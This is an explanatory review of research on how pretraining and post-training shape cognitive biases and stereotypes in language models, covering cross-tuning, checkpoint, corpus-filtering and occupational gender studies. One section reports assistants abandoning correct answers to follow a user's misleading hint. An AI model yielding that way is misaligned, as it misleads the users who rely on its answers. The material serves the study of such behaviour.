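The simplest way to find out which stage of training made a model biased is to compare a base model with the assistant built from it. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) did this for three families of models in *Instructed to Bias*, testing for belief bias, the certainty effect and the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option changes the choice between two others. For example, someone undecided between a cheap phone and a better, more expensive one may choose the expensive one after seeing a third phone that is slightly worse than it and costs even more.

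The table gives some of the scores before and after post-training, which for GPT-3 included human feedback.

| Bias | GPT-3 | T5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |

The belief bias scores compare a model's accuracy on arguments where common sense points to the right answer with its accuracy on arguments that have the same logic but are about invented things, such as "zint" and "thade". A model that relied only on logic would score zero. All the increases in the table were statistically significant except T5's on the certainty effect.

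The decoy results were mixed. GPT-3's base model chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was. The T5 assistant already preferred the more expensive product in nearly every control question, so a decoy could do little to strengthen that preference.

Instruction tuning may have created these biases, or it may have let the base models act on biases they already had. A base model's low score may only mean that it couldn't follow the question. Among the GPT models, belief bias rose together with accuracy on the same logic task. Mistral's base model became more biased after it saw a few examples of the format, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one. Its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the instruction-tuned version's 0.29. But the other base models still had low scores after seeing examples.

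The researchers also measured the two kinds of model differently. The assistants wrote out their answers, but the base models tended to reply with more questions, so the researchers compared the probabilities the base models assigned to a fixed list of answers. *Instructed to Bias* leaves open whether the biases come from pretraining, later training or both.

### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak and colleagues returned to the question in 2025 with a method they call cross-tuning. They chose two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, because both had public training data and their assistants had clearly different biases. OLMo's assistant was trained on the conversations in Tulu-2, and T5's assistant, Flan-T5, was trained on the short tasks in Flan. On valid arguments, the belief bias score was −0.32 for the OLMo assistant and 0.50 for Flan-T5.

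They then trained each base model on each dataset, using three random seeds for each of the four combinations, which gave 12 new models. If biases come from the instruction data, OLMo and T5 should develop similar biases after training on the same dataset. If they come from the base model, each base model should keep much the same biases whichever dataset it is trained on. They tested each new model for 32 biases, the 30 from Malberg and colleagues plus the certainty effect and belief bias on valid arguments.

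Updating every weight in models of this size is expensive, so Itzhak and colleagues used a cheaper method called LoRA. It freezes each table of weights $W$ and learns a small correction:

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scale, $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. With $r=256$, one of the sizes they tried, a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers requires training about 2.1 million numbers instead of 16.8 million. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu-2. As a check, they required the new models to achieve at least 85% of the original assistants' gain over the base models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

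The biases depended partly on chance. With OLMo and Tulu-2, the three seeds gave status-quo bias scores of −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. With T5 and Flan, the scores for in-group favouritism were −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67. Someone who trained only one of these models could have reported a strong bias or none, depending on the seed.

Averaging over the seeds helped only somewhat. The averages had a correlation of 0.49 with the original OLMo assistant's scores and 0.59 with Flan-T5's, so the shared variation (the square of the correlation) was about a quarter for OLMo and a third for Flan-T5.

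### How closely the models group

Each model's 32 scores form a list, which Itzhak and colleagues call a bias vector. The distance between two such lists measures how much the models' biases differ. To judge a proposed grouping of the models, they used the silhouette score. For model $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other models in its group and $b_i$ its average distance to the models in the other group. Then

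$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

and the silhouette score of the grouping is the average of $s_i$ over all models. It approaches 1 when the groups are compact and far apart. It is about 0 when models are as far from their own group as from the other, and negative when they are closer to the other group.

Itzhak and colleagues computed the score twice, once with one number per bias and once with a separate number for each of the 200 scenarios for each of 30 biases. They also checked the result on six assistants that other groups had built from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Each assistant was trained on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. The row for groups found without labels comes from k-means, an algorithm that groups the models using only their scores.

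| Grouping | OLMo and T5, by bias | OLMo and T5, by scenario | Llama 2 and Mistral, by scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| Found without labels | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |

Grouping by base model fits better than grouping by instruction data in every column. K-means clustering of the scenario scores for OLMo and T5, without using information about the base models, separated the two with only two exceptions. From this, Itzhak and colleagues conclude that cognitive biases come mainly from pretraining and that instruction tuning adjusts them only slightly.

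The groups are only weakly separated, though. The average distance was 1.183 between models with the same base and 1.327 between models with different bases, so sharing a base brought two models only about 11% closer. Sharing instruction data brought them about 4% closer. Most of the differences between the models have some other cause, such as the seed or the particular combination of base and data.

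The statistical test is also less decisive than it seems, because it treats every model as independent. Itzhak and colleagues shuffled the group labels 100 times, and the grouping by base model beat at least 95% of the shuffled groupings. But the models come from only four combinations of base model and data, and the three runs of each combination are likely to be alike. Four combinations can form two pairs in only three ways, so the grouping by base model could easily be the best of the three by luck.

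The Llama 2 and Mistral result is a useful addition because the models' developers trained all the weights, so LoRA can't explain it. But six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so a shuffling test could not reach the usual 5% level whatever the scores were. Two of the three Llama assistants were also trained on ShareGPT and two of the three Mistral assistants on Tulu-2, so the effects of the base model and the finetuning data can't be fully separated.

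### Which biases followed the base model

The silhouette score does not show differences between biases. The next table shows the individual scores that Itzhak and colleagues published, averaged over the three seeds. The two original assistants are on the right.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan | Original OLMo assistant | Original Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
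| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.32 | 0.50 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

Framing and belief bias vary mainly with the base model. OLMo shows a strong framing effect and T5 a weak one, whichever instruction dataset they are trained on. Anchoring also tends to vary with the base model, but less clearly, since one of the three T5 models trained on Tulu-2 showed no anchoring. Loss aversion varies with the instruction data instead. It appears in both models after training on Tulu-2 and in neither after training on Flan, so pretraining is a poor explanation for at least one of the best-known biases.

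The original assistants' scores complicate this picture. Flan-T5 has a framing score of 0.44, higher than the original OLMo assistant's, but the new T5 models score only 0.11 and 0.13. Flan-T5's belief bias is 0.50, but training T5 with LoRA on the smaller Flan dataset raised the base model's bias only from −0.03 to 0.10, about a quarter of the increase that the experiment was meant to explain. Lighter training should leave more of the base model intact, which would favour the conclusion that the base model matters most. The MMLU check can't rule this out, because a model may regain most of its general knowledge without regaining its biases.

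### What "pretraining" covers here

OLMo and T5 differ in more than their training text. OLMo reads from left to right and learned to predict the next token. T5 is larger, has a separate part that reads the whole prompt in both directions, and learned to restore missing stretches of text. Any of these differences could affect how a model responds to an anchor or to the order of options, so the experiment shows an effect of the base model as a whole but doesn't show that the corpus caused it. Llama 2 and Mistral are much more alike in design, which makes their result better evidence about data. Still, their developers made many other different choices, and neither corpus is public.

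The experiment also can't detect a change that all instruction data would cause. Suppose one base model has a bias score of 0.05, another has 0.15, and instruction tuning adds 0.40 whichever dataset is used. The tuned models will score 0.45 and 0.55. Their scores will group perfectly by base model, even though instruction tuning caused most of the bias in both.

Something like this may have happened with belief bias on invalid arguments, which rose from 0.00 to 0.53 in the original OLMo assistant and from 0.03 to 0.39 in Flan-T5. Itzhak and colleagues left it out of the 32 biases. They looked for biases on which the two assistants differed, which is sensible for a swap but excludes a bias that instruction tuning increased in both.

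They describe their finding as a latent bias that a model acquires in pretraining and that later training makes visible, but their design assumes this. On valid arguments, base OLMo scored 0.04 and base T5 scored −0.03, so the large difference between the instruction-tuned models was not visible before tuning. The base models may have differed in some hidden way that determined how they responded to instruction tuning, but the experiment didn't measure it.

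### Moral advice before and after chat training

Cheung and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about two other biases, the preference for inaction and the tendency to answer "no". The fourth study in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), the journal version of their research on moral advice, examined where these biases come from. Dolan reports that it compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat assistant, and Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. The chat assistant showed both biases strongly, while the base model and Centaur showed neither.

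Centaur also went through further training, so fine-tuning does not automatically produce the biases. Something specific to chat training must have produced them or brought them out. Maier told Dolan that efforts to match what the company and its users considered good behaviour "induced the biases documented in our paper".

That claim is stronger than the comparison supports. Developers train a chat assistant in several steps, and Cheung and colleagues compared only the finished versions, so their results can't show whether the biases came from human ratings or from the examples used in instruction tuning. Llama 3.1 is also only one family of models. If the base model's answers were erratic, it would show no steady preference for inaction even if it had learned one.

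The tendency to say "no" may not be a single bias either. In a printed choice between "yes" and "no", the answer "no" is a word, a position on the page and a rejection of what the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these in ten recent models, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. The questions asked either whether the model approved of an action or whether it opposed it, and either answer could come first. Let $d_1$ be the pull towards "yes" when "yes" comes first, and $d_2$ the pull towards "yes" when it comes second. Then

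$$b_{\text{word}}=\frac{d_1+d_2}{2},\qquad b_{\text{position}}=\frac{d_1-d_2}{2}$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, $d_1$ was −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. Of this, −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from the position, so the model favoured both the word "no" and whichever answer came last. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased, at −0.08, but favoured the affirmative answer by 0.42 when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B and varied their order and meaning.

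These biases could have different origins. Chat training might make a model favour a word such as "no", while a tendency to choose the last option could come from the architecture. Researchers would have to measure each bias in both the base model and the assistant to tell which ones chat training changed.

### Base models that only look unbiased

A base model has never learned the chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. Two papers from 2026 that share three authors show how much this can distort a comparison. Both concern hints, such as a user saying "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question when B is wrong.

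In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (July 2026), Gupta, Zhang and colleagues gave five base models the same prompts as the assistants trained from them. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly without a misleading cue but answered wrongly, as the cue suggested, when one was added. Llama 3.1 8B had 11 such cases as a base model and about 5,950 as an assistant. In three other families, the base model had less than 4% as many cases as the assistant. Only Qwen 2.5 7B had fewer cases after post-training, with 5,580 before and about 3,680 after. The paper attributes this susceptibility to misleading cues largely to post-training.

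In October, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) found a problem with counting the correct answers a model abandons after a hint. Four of the six base models tested could barely answer the questions in chat format even without a hint, so they had few correct answers to abandon. Suppose a base model answers 50 of 1,000 questions correctly without a hint, the assistant trained from it answers 700 correctly, and each abandons half its correct answers after a hint. The counts would be 25 and 350, even though the two models are equally easy to sway.

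When the same questions came as plain text, base models often followed hints. Post-training made models significantly less likely to give up a correct answer in four of the six families and significantly more likely in one, OLMo 2, where the rate rose from 0.33 to 0.43. That increase was no longer significant when the researchers scored the text the models wrote instead of the probabilities of the answer letters.

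Further experiments in *Many Biases, One Circuit* suggest that the mechanism already exists in the base model. In three of the five models examined, eight attention heads (units within a layer that determine which earlier tokens to draw on) accounted for most of the effect of four kinds of hint. Copying the base model's settings for some of these heads into an assistant barely changed how often it gave way to the hints.

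They also trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples with no hints in them. In chat format, it followed hints at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Even without this training, placing eight ordinary chat turns before a question raised the rate of following hints from 0.22 to 0.69 on one set of questions. The same eight texts did not have this effect when written as question-and-answer pairs without the chat roles. Little in these examples could have taught the model to follow hints, so they probably made it apply an existing tendency in a new format.

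Later training still changed how strong the habit was. In 12 of 13 comparisons, hints influenced assistants more just after the final reinforcement learning stage than just before it. That stage used automatic checks instead of human ratings, so a bias can grow even in training without human raters. The training recipe also mattered. Meta's own assistant and Tulu 3 both start from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, but hints raised the probability of the wrong answer by about 0.15 less in Meta's assistant than in Tulu 3.

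The problem with format weakens but doesn't refute the evidence from *Instructed to Bias* and from Cheung and colleagues' Llama comparison that post-training creates biases. Giving way to a hint differs from preferring certainty or inaction, and most base models in *Instructed to Bias* still had low scores after seeing examples of the format.

### Anchoring and confidence

Owusu and Feldman (2026) studied anchoring in numerical estimates. According to the summary in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), they also found that post-training influences the effect of an anchor, as does the model's confidence. Confident models could resist an anchor even when they were wrong, while models with low confidence moved towards it even when their answers had been accurate.

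Differences in confidence could explain how post-training changes anchoring without adding or removing a tendency to anchor. A model that gives 60 a probability of 0.9 before it sees an anchor of 87 will probably still answer 60 afterwards. If its probability is spread evenly from 40 to 80, even a weak effect from the anchor can change the answer. Training that makes a model more confident would then reduce the measured bias, whether or not the confidence was justified.

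*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* also cites an experiment that found effects related to anchoring in models' relatively shallow layers, which process the prompt early. The heads that *Many Biases, One Circuit* linked to hints were in middle and late layers. Anchoring and hints may therefore work through different mechanisms, and evidence about where one arises may not apply to the other.

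### Why the results are compatible

The cross-tuning experiment compared assistants with one another, while Cheung and colleagues compared an assistant with its own base model. Both findings can be right, because the base model may determine how assistants differ even if chat training raises a bias in all of them. The studies also tested different biases. The 32 in the cross-tuning experiment, most of which come from tests about managers' decisions, don't include a preference for inaction or a tendency to say "no".

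Post-training doesn't always make models more biased, either. Kraishan cites an early study in which intuitive errors found in older GPT models weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested how well 120 base models and the assistants built from them predicted more than 10,000 human decisions. Base models won by nearly ten to one in repeated games such as bargaining, where people retaliate and return favours. The assistants predicted better in one-off textbook games and in choices between lotteries, where people are more likely to do what theory recommends. They conclude that post-training pushes models towards the textbook answer. Predicting other people's choices is a different task from choosing, but the result doesn't fit well with the idea that post-training simply makes models more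 like biased humans. For social bias, the evidence points more towards pretraining as the source, since Yahia and colleagues found that stereotype scores changed only slightly during post-training.

To separate the effect of the corpus from everything else, researchers could pretrain the same architecture on two different corpora and then give both models identical post-training. Itzhak and colleagues considered this experiment but rejected it as too costly. They still suggest that developers address biases during pretraining, which is a reasonable idea to test. However, they never changed a pretraining corpus, and a bias that depends on the base model might come from its architecture or training objective rather than its corpus.

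## Studies of checkpoints and training text: when stereotypes appear and what they follow

The cross-tuning experiment compared finished models, so it couldn't show when a bias appeared or what in the text it came from. Saved checkpoints can show when a bias appears, and an open corpus can help identify its source. The largest study of this kind, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, covers more than 780 checkpoints but only examines social stereotypes. Yahia and colleagues used StereoSet and a revised version of CrowS-Pairs with 1,677 sentence pairs.

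The table shows OLMo 2 1B at different points in its training. The last column gives its accuracy on WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, where guessing scores 50%.

| Point in training | Share of pretraining completed | Stereotype preferred (CrowS-Pairs) | Pronoun puzzles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0% | 46.1% | 51.5% |
| Step 10,000 | 0.5% | 54.9% | 50.6% |
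| Step 130,000 | 6.8% | 58.1% | 58.6% |
| End of pretraining | 100% | 59.7% | 65.7% |
| End of mid-training | 100% | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| Finished assistant | 100% | 59.7% | 64.0% |

About two-thirds of the rise came in the first 0.5% of pretraining, and almost nine-tenths in the first 7%. The preferences also appeared early in the larger OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and in Pythia 1B, an older open model trained on a different corpus. Pythia 1B went from 43.6% to 55.9%, with about three-quarters of that rise in the first 8% of training.

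Yahia and colleagues argue that stereotypes develop alongside general language ability, because both come from learning which words tend to appear together. During pretraining, the CrowS-Pairs score correlated at 0.90 with how well the model predicted the last word of a story. But any two curves that rise steeply and then flatten will correlate strongly. The pronoun puzzles fit the argument less well. At step 10,000 the model still did no better than chance on them, although it already favoured stereotypes, and half of its improvement on the puzzles came after the stereotype score had levelled off. A bias that depends on understanding a whole question, as framing probably does, could therefore appear much later than stereotypes do.

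### What an untrained model prefers

An untrained model has read nothing, so it can't hold stereotypes. Yet OLMo 2 1B preferred the stereotypical sentence in only 21% of the pairs about religion before training began, and Pythia 1B in 27%. The scoring method probably explains this. An untrained model gives roughly equal probability to each of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary, so a sentence of $T$ tokens gets a log-probability of about $-T\log V$. Yahia and colleagues divide this by the sentence's length in bytes, $B$, and choose the sentence with the higher value of

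$$-\frac{T}{B}\log V$$

The winner is whichever sentence has more letters per token, whatever it means.

The change in a score during training is better evidence of what a model learned than the final score's distance from 50%. After pretraining, OLMo 2 1B scored 43% on religion, which looks like a preference against stereotypes. But the score had doubled since the start of training, so the model may well have learned religious stereotypes that the benchmark's wording partly hides. On gender, the final score of 65% looks high, but the model started at 57%, so only 8 of the 15 points above 50% appeared during training.

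### Which words appear together

To test whether preferences follow the corpus, Yahia and colleagues measured how strongly pairs of words are associated in it. They used pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares how often two words appear together with how often each appears at all:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(u,v)=\log_2\frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}\approx\log_2\frac{c_{40}(u,v)\,M}{c(u)\,c(v)}$$

Here $M$ is the number of words in the corpus, $c(u)$ and $c(v)$ are the counts of the two words, and $c_{40}(u,v)$ is the number of times $u$ appears within 40 words of $v$. They add 1 to each count to avoid zeros.

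Take an invented corpus of 100 million words in which "Italy" appears 10,000 times, "lazy" 2,000 times and "diligent" 1,000 times. Suppose "lazy" is near 64 of the mentions of Italy and "diligent" is near 16. The raw counts differ by a factor of four, but "lazy" is also twice as common in general. The PMI is $\log_2 320$, or 8.3, for "lazy" and $\log_2 160$, or 7.3, for "diligent". The difference of 1 means that Italy's association with "lazy" is twice as strong as its association with "diligent". (Neither value means much alone. With a window of 40 words on each side, two unrelated words would already score about 6.3.)

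Yahia and colleagues computed this difference for every item in the two benchmarks, using samples of the text that OLMo and Pythia were trained on. At each checkpoint, they ranked the items once by this difference and once by the model's preference for the stereotype, then measured how well the two rankings agreed after controlling for word frequency and sentence length. The untrained models showed no positive correlation, but from step 2,000 onwards both models showed a positive correlation on both benchmarks. In OLMo 2 1B, the correlation rose sharply early in pretraining and then stayed fairly stable, including through post-training.

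At step 2,000, OLMo 2 1B preferred the stereotype in only 48% of CrowS-Pairs items, so the correlation appeared before any overall preference for stereotypes. The model had begun to favour the stereotype in the items where the corpus favoured it, which fits the theory of imitation better than a rise in the average would.

The link between co-occurrence and stereotypes is still only a correlation. Counts ignore meaning, so "Italians are not lazy" adds to the count for Italians and laziness as much as an insult does. Other features of the text may accompany co-occurrence and be the actual cause of the stereotypes. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined speech translation, where a system often has to choose a grammatical gender. None of the models in that study closely followed the ratio of masculine to feminine forms for each term in its training data. They instead picked up the general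 lean towards the masculine. Correcting the ratio for one profession might therefore do little to change how a model treats that profession.

### Ten seeds and 25 data recipes

If the corpus determines the bias, changing the corpus should change the bias, but changing the random seed should not. Yahia and colleagues tested both predictions on models that other researchers had trained.

To test the effect of random seeds, they used ten copies of Pythia 410M that differ only in their starting weights and the order of the data. The copies followed similar paths, and their final CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%. But their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4 percentage points, from about 46% to 65%.

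That spread amounts to only 14 of 72 sentence pairs. If ten models chose at random on each pair, with suitably weighted odds, their scores would typically spread over about 18 points. The result is therefore stronger evidence that small benchmark categories give unreliable scores than that seeds create different prejudices. A developer also cannot fix bias by picking a good seed, because the copy closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs was not the closest on StereoSet.

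The corpus comparison used 25 models from the DataDecide project. Each has about a billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. The models differ only in their data recipe. Some recipes leave out a source, such as Reddit. Others apply a quality filter, a program that scores documents and keeps only those with the highest scores. The table shows some of the results.

| Data recipe | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
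|---|---|---|
| Falcon+CC, a web corpus | 56.1% | 61.7% |
| Falcon+CC, top 10% by general quality | 59.8% | 63.7% |
| DCLM-Baseline, another web corpus | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 10% by general quality | 57.3% | 62.9% |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 10% by educational value | 55.4% | 60.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 3% by educational value | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| Dolma 1.7, a mixture of sources | 56.2% | 61.0% |
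| Dolma 1.7 without Reddit | 56.3% | 60.4% |

The same kind of quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points on one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 on the other, while the StereoSet score rose on both. Removing Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Mixing two corpora also gave unpredictable results. A blend of 75% DCLM-Baseline and 25% Dolma scored higher on StereoSet than either corpus alone.

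Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because each recipe had only one training run. Among the Pythia copies, the CrowS-Pairs scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. If the same holds for the DataDecide models, two runs on identical data would differ by more than 3.4 points about one time in twenty. The fall of 1.9 points would be well within that range, and the rise of 3.7 just outside it. Random seeds alone could account for about half the variance among all 25 recipes.

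The educational filter is the most interesting exception. The version that kept 3% of the corpus scored 7.2 points lower than the unfiltered corpus on CrowS-Pairs, a difference that is hard to attribute to the random seed. All four versions that Yahia and colleagues scored were lower on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, although one was only barely lower. This may be because textbooks and lessons contain fewer casual stereotypes than the rest of the web. But the improvement on StereoSet was never more than about two points, and keeping only 3% of a corpus discards much that a model might need.

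These results are mostly discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix bias by choosing a corpus. All 25 models preferred stereotypes more than half the time on both benchmarks. "Higher quality" text was not reliably less stereotyped, and a filter that helped on one corpus would need testing again on the next, with several seeds and more than one benchmark. However, none of these filters was designed to remove stereotypes, so the results provide little evidence about changes that target stereotypes directly, such as retraining on text with swapped pronouns.

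### Restoring one internal state at a time

Scores that stay level through post-training could hide a change inside the model. An assistant might reach the same preference by a different route. Yahia and colleagues looked for such a change with activation patching, a method that damages a model's internal activity and then repairs one piece of it at a time. For the sentences about Italy, it works as follows:

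1. The model reads "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the version with "diligent". The researchers save its internal state, a list of numbers, for every token at every layer. They also record how much more probable it finds the stereotypical sentence.
2. They run both sentences again but add random noise to the numbers that represent "Italy". The model can no longer tell clearly which country the sentence is about, and its preference usually shrinks.
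3. They repeat the noisy run, this time putting back the saved state for one token at one layer.
4. If much of the preference returns, that state helped to cause it. They do this for each token and layer in turn, which produces a map of where the preference comes from.

The measure is the share of the lost preference that returns:

$$\mathrm{NIE}=\frac{\text{restored}-\text{corrupted}}{\text{clean}-\text{corrupted}}$$

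For gender stereotypes in OLMo 2 1B before post-training, the average preference, measured as a difference in average log-probability per token, was 0.241 in the clean run and 0.145 in the noisy one. Restoring the state of the group word at the first layer raised the preference to about 0.212, which recovered about 70% of the drop (an NIE of 0.70).

They made these maps for OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, before and after post-training, for stereotypes about gender, race and profession. The maps barely changed, with a largest difference of 0.17 between matching points. They also repaired each assistant with a state saved from its base model, and each base model with a state saved from its assistant. At the group word in the first layer, these transplanted states restored the preference about as well as the model's own states did, differing by at most 0.024. The strength of the preferences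 changed more, ranging from a 14% increase for professions in OLMo 2 to a 9% decrease for professions in Llama 3.2.

The finding is weaker than it first appears, because post-training had hardly changed the weights. The typical similarity between matching tables of weights before and after post-training was 0.995 for OLMo 2 and above 0.9999 for Qwen2.5, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. States from two networks this similar might be interchangeable for almost any behaviour. A useful control would run the same test on a behaviour that post-training is known to change, such as refusing harmful requests.

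In OLMo 2 1B, 60% of the gender preference remained when noise obscured the group word. The noise may have left some information about the word, but some of the preference that StereoSet measures may also have nothing to do with the group. For instance, the model may find the stereotypical word more probable in any sentence.

### Gender from the corpus to the assistant

Sentence probabilities show which of two given sentences a model rates as more likely, but not what it writes when it can write freely. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared training text with model output for 220 occupations. The researchers counted male and female words in sentences from Dolma, the corpus used to train the first OLMo 7B, and then had the model write more than three million short texts about people in those jobs.

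Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, led by "homemaker" at 85%. Thaler and colleagues summarised the imbalance by measuring how far the share of women in each occupation was from one half. An average distance of 0.25 corresponds to a split of 75 to 25.

| Sector | Corpus | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
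| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Construction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Cleaning | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| All occupations | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The base model exaggerated the imbalance in its corpus. Preference tuning brought the average imbalance back to the corpus's level, but now because the model showed women more often than men in most occupations. Typically male jobs still had fewer women than other jobs did. Tuning raised the share of women most in fields such as science and engineering and least in manual work.

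Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a similar shift in the newer OLMo 3 7B. They asked the model for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating a gender, and used a second model to identify the gender in each story. The odds that the character was a woman were 2.3 times the base model's after instruction tuning, 2.8 times after preference tuning and 3.1 times after reinforcement learning. Odds 3.1 times as high would raise the share of women in an occupation from 50% to 76%, or from 10% to 26%. All the occupations shift towards women, but their order stays the same, so a mechanic is still much less likely than a nurse to be a woman.

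The training text doesn't readily explain the shift. In the instruction data, female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. A model that matched those associations would have shifted toward men, not women. Thaler and colleagues had suggested that more balanced instruction data made their model more balanced. That may be true of the earlier data, but balanced data alone can't explain why a model would go past balance and favor women.

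When the gender was given, post-training made the content of stories about men considerably more varied at every stage, according to Gadhia and colleagues. Stories about women became slightly more varied after instruction tuning, but by the later stages they were not significantly more varied than the base model's.

These results are compatible with the level scores that Yahia and colleagues found, because the two groups measured different things. The sentence pairs test whether a model ranks "nurse" as a more female job than "mechanic", and a model can keep that ranking while writing about more women in both jobs. Larger models may change in more complicated ways. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B, which is five times the size of the largest model whose checkpoints Yahia and colleagues scored. Alignment sharply reduced the model's explicit bias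 against Black people. But in indirect prompts, where "black" could mean a race or a colour, the aligned model linked the word with negativity, guilt and weapons more often than the base model did.

### Whether the correction has to come in pretraining

Evidence from Yahia and colleagues suggests that stereotype preferences appear early and that ordinary later training leaves them mostly in place. Their conclusion that effective debiasing requires changes during pretraining goes further than this evidence, because they did not try to remove a bias at any stage.

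When a score levels off during pretraining, the preference it measures may be permanent, or it may be easy to shift with different text. If the mixture of text stays much the same throughout, the score would level off either way, because nothing would push a model that has already matched the text's associations to change. The score stayed level when mid-training introduced different text, but nobody had chosen that text to counter stereotypes. The stories about occupations show that post-training can greatly change what a model writes about women and men, even when no one seems to have intended the result. To settle the question, researchers would have to apply the same correction at several points in training and compare the effects.

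In *Position*, a paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) make a more general case for working on pretraining. They criticise the habit of repairing finished models without asking how they came to behave as they do. One of their examples is DALL-E 2, an image generator that drew mostly white men when asked for a chief executive. OpenAI responded by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which changed the pictures but not the model.

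Biderman and colleagues propose three increasingly difficult tests of whether researchers understand training: predicting a property of a model before training ends, adjusting training partway through to change that property, and designing a procedure that reliably produces it. Developers can already predict a model's overall loss from smaller runs, but Biderman and colleagues say that researchers can't yet pass even the first test for social bias. Suppose a developer wants an image generator's pictures of each profession to include the same share of women as that profession does in the United States. Matching the share of women in the training images to that target is not enough, and no known training method achieves it. The occupation studies suggest that text models pose the same difficulty, since the base OLMo exaggerated the proportions in its corpus and the assistants' proportions differed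 from those in their instruction data.

Biderman and colleagues also suggest that developers could rebalance the data when they see a bias emerging. This would be difficult with stereotypes, because most of OLMo 2 1B's preference for them was in place after half a percent of pretraining. A developer would have to prepare the balanced data beforehand or rely on later text to undo what the model had learned. Biderman and colleagues accept that quick repairs to finished models are often necessary in the meantime.

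### No comparable record for anchoring or framing

No published study appears to have followed anchoring or framing through the checkpoints of pretraining. In July, Gupta and colleagues published a comparison of misleading hints, but it covered only two points for each model family, the base model and the assistant. Its results look quite unlike those for stereotypes. In four of the five families, the internal pattern that separated questions where the assistant gave way to the hint from those where it did not was weak in the base model and pointed in a largely different direction. The unfamiliar chat format could have caused some of that difference, as it did in the counts of abandoned answers.

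*CxMP* (2026), a test of grammar, comes closest to showing how a reasoning error develops during training. It checks whether a model can identify who did what in sentences such as "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt". A model may correctly name Gianna as the person who provided the receipt, then name Gianna again when the two women swap roles. It seems to rely on a shortcut, such as choosing whichever name comes first or is nearest. The study tracks these shortcuts across the checkpoints of OLMo 2. The errors are systematic and the right answer can be computed, but the task involves no judgement about money, risk or treatment.

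In a similar study of anchoring, early checkpoints would have trouble answering the questions, as they did on BBQ. Yahia and colleagues also found that OLMo 2 1B and 7B strongly favoured particular answer letters on BBQ, both during pretraining and after post-training. A model that nearly always answers "A" will show almost no bias on such a test, whatever it has learned. Researchers could avoid this by comparing the probabilities that a checkpoint gives to different numbers with and without an anchor earlier in the text. That would show when an anchor first affects those probabilities, but not whether it affects a decision.

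## Retraining on changed text: swapping, rewriting and removing

Checkpoints show that models start to prefer stereotypes early in pretraining, but they don't show whether different text could still change that preference. To find out, researchers have to change the text and train the model again.

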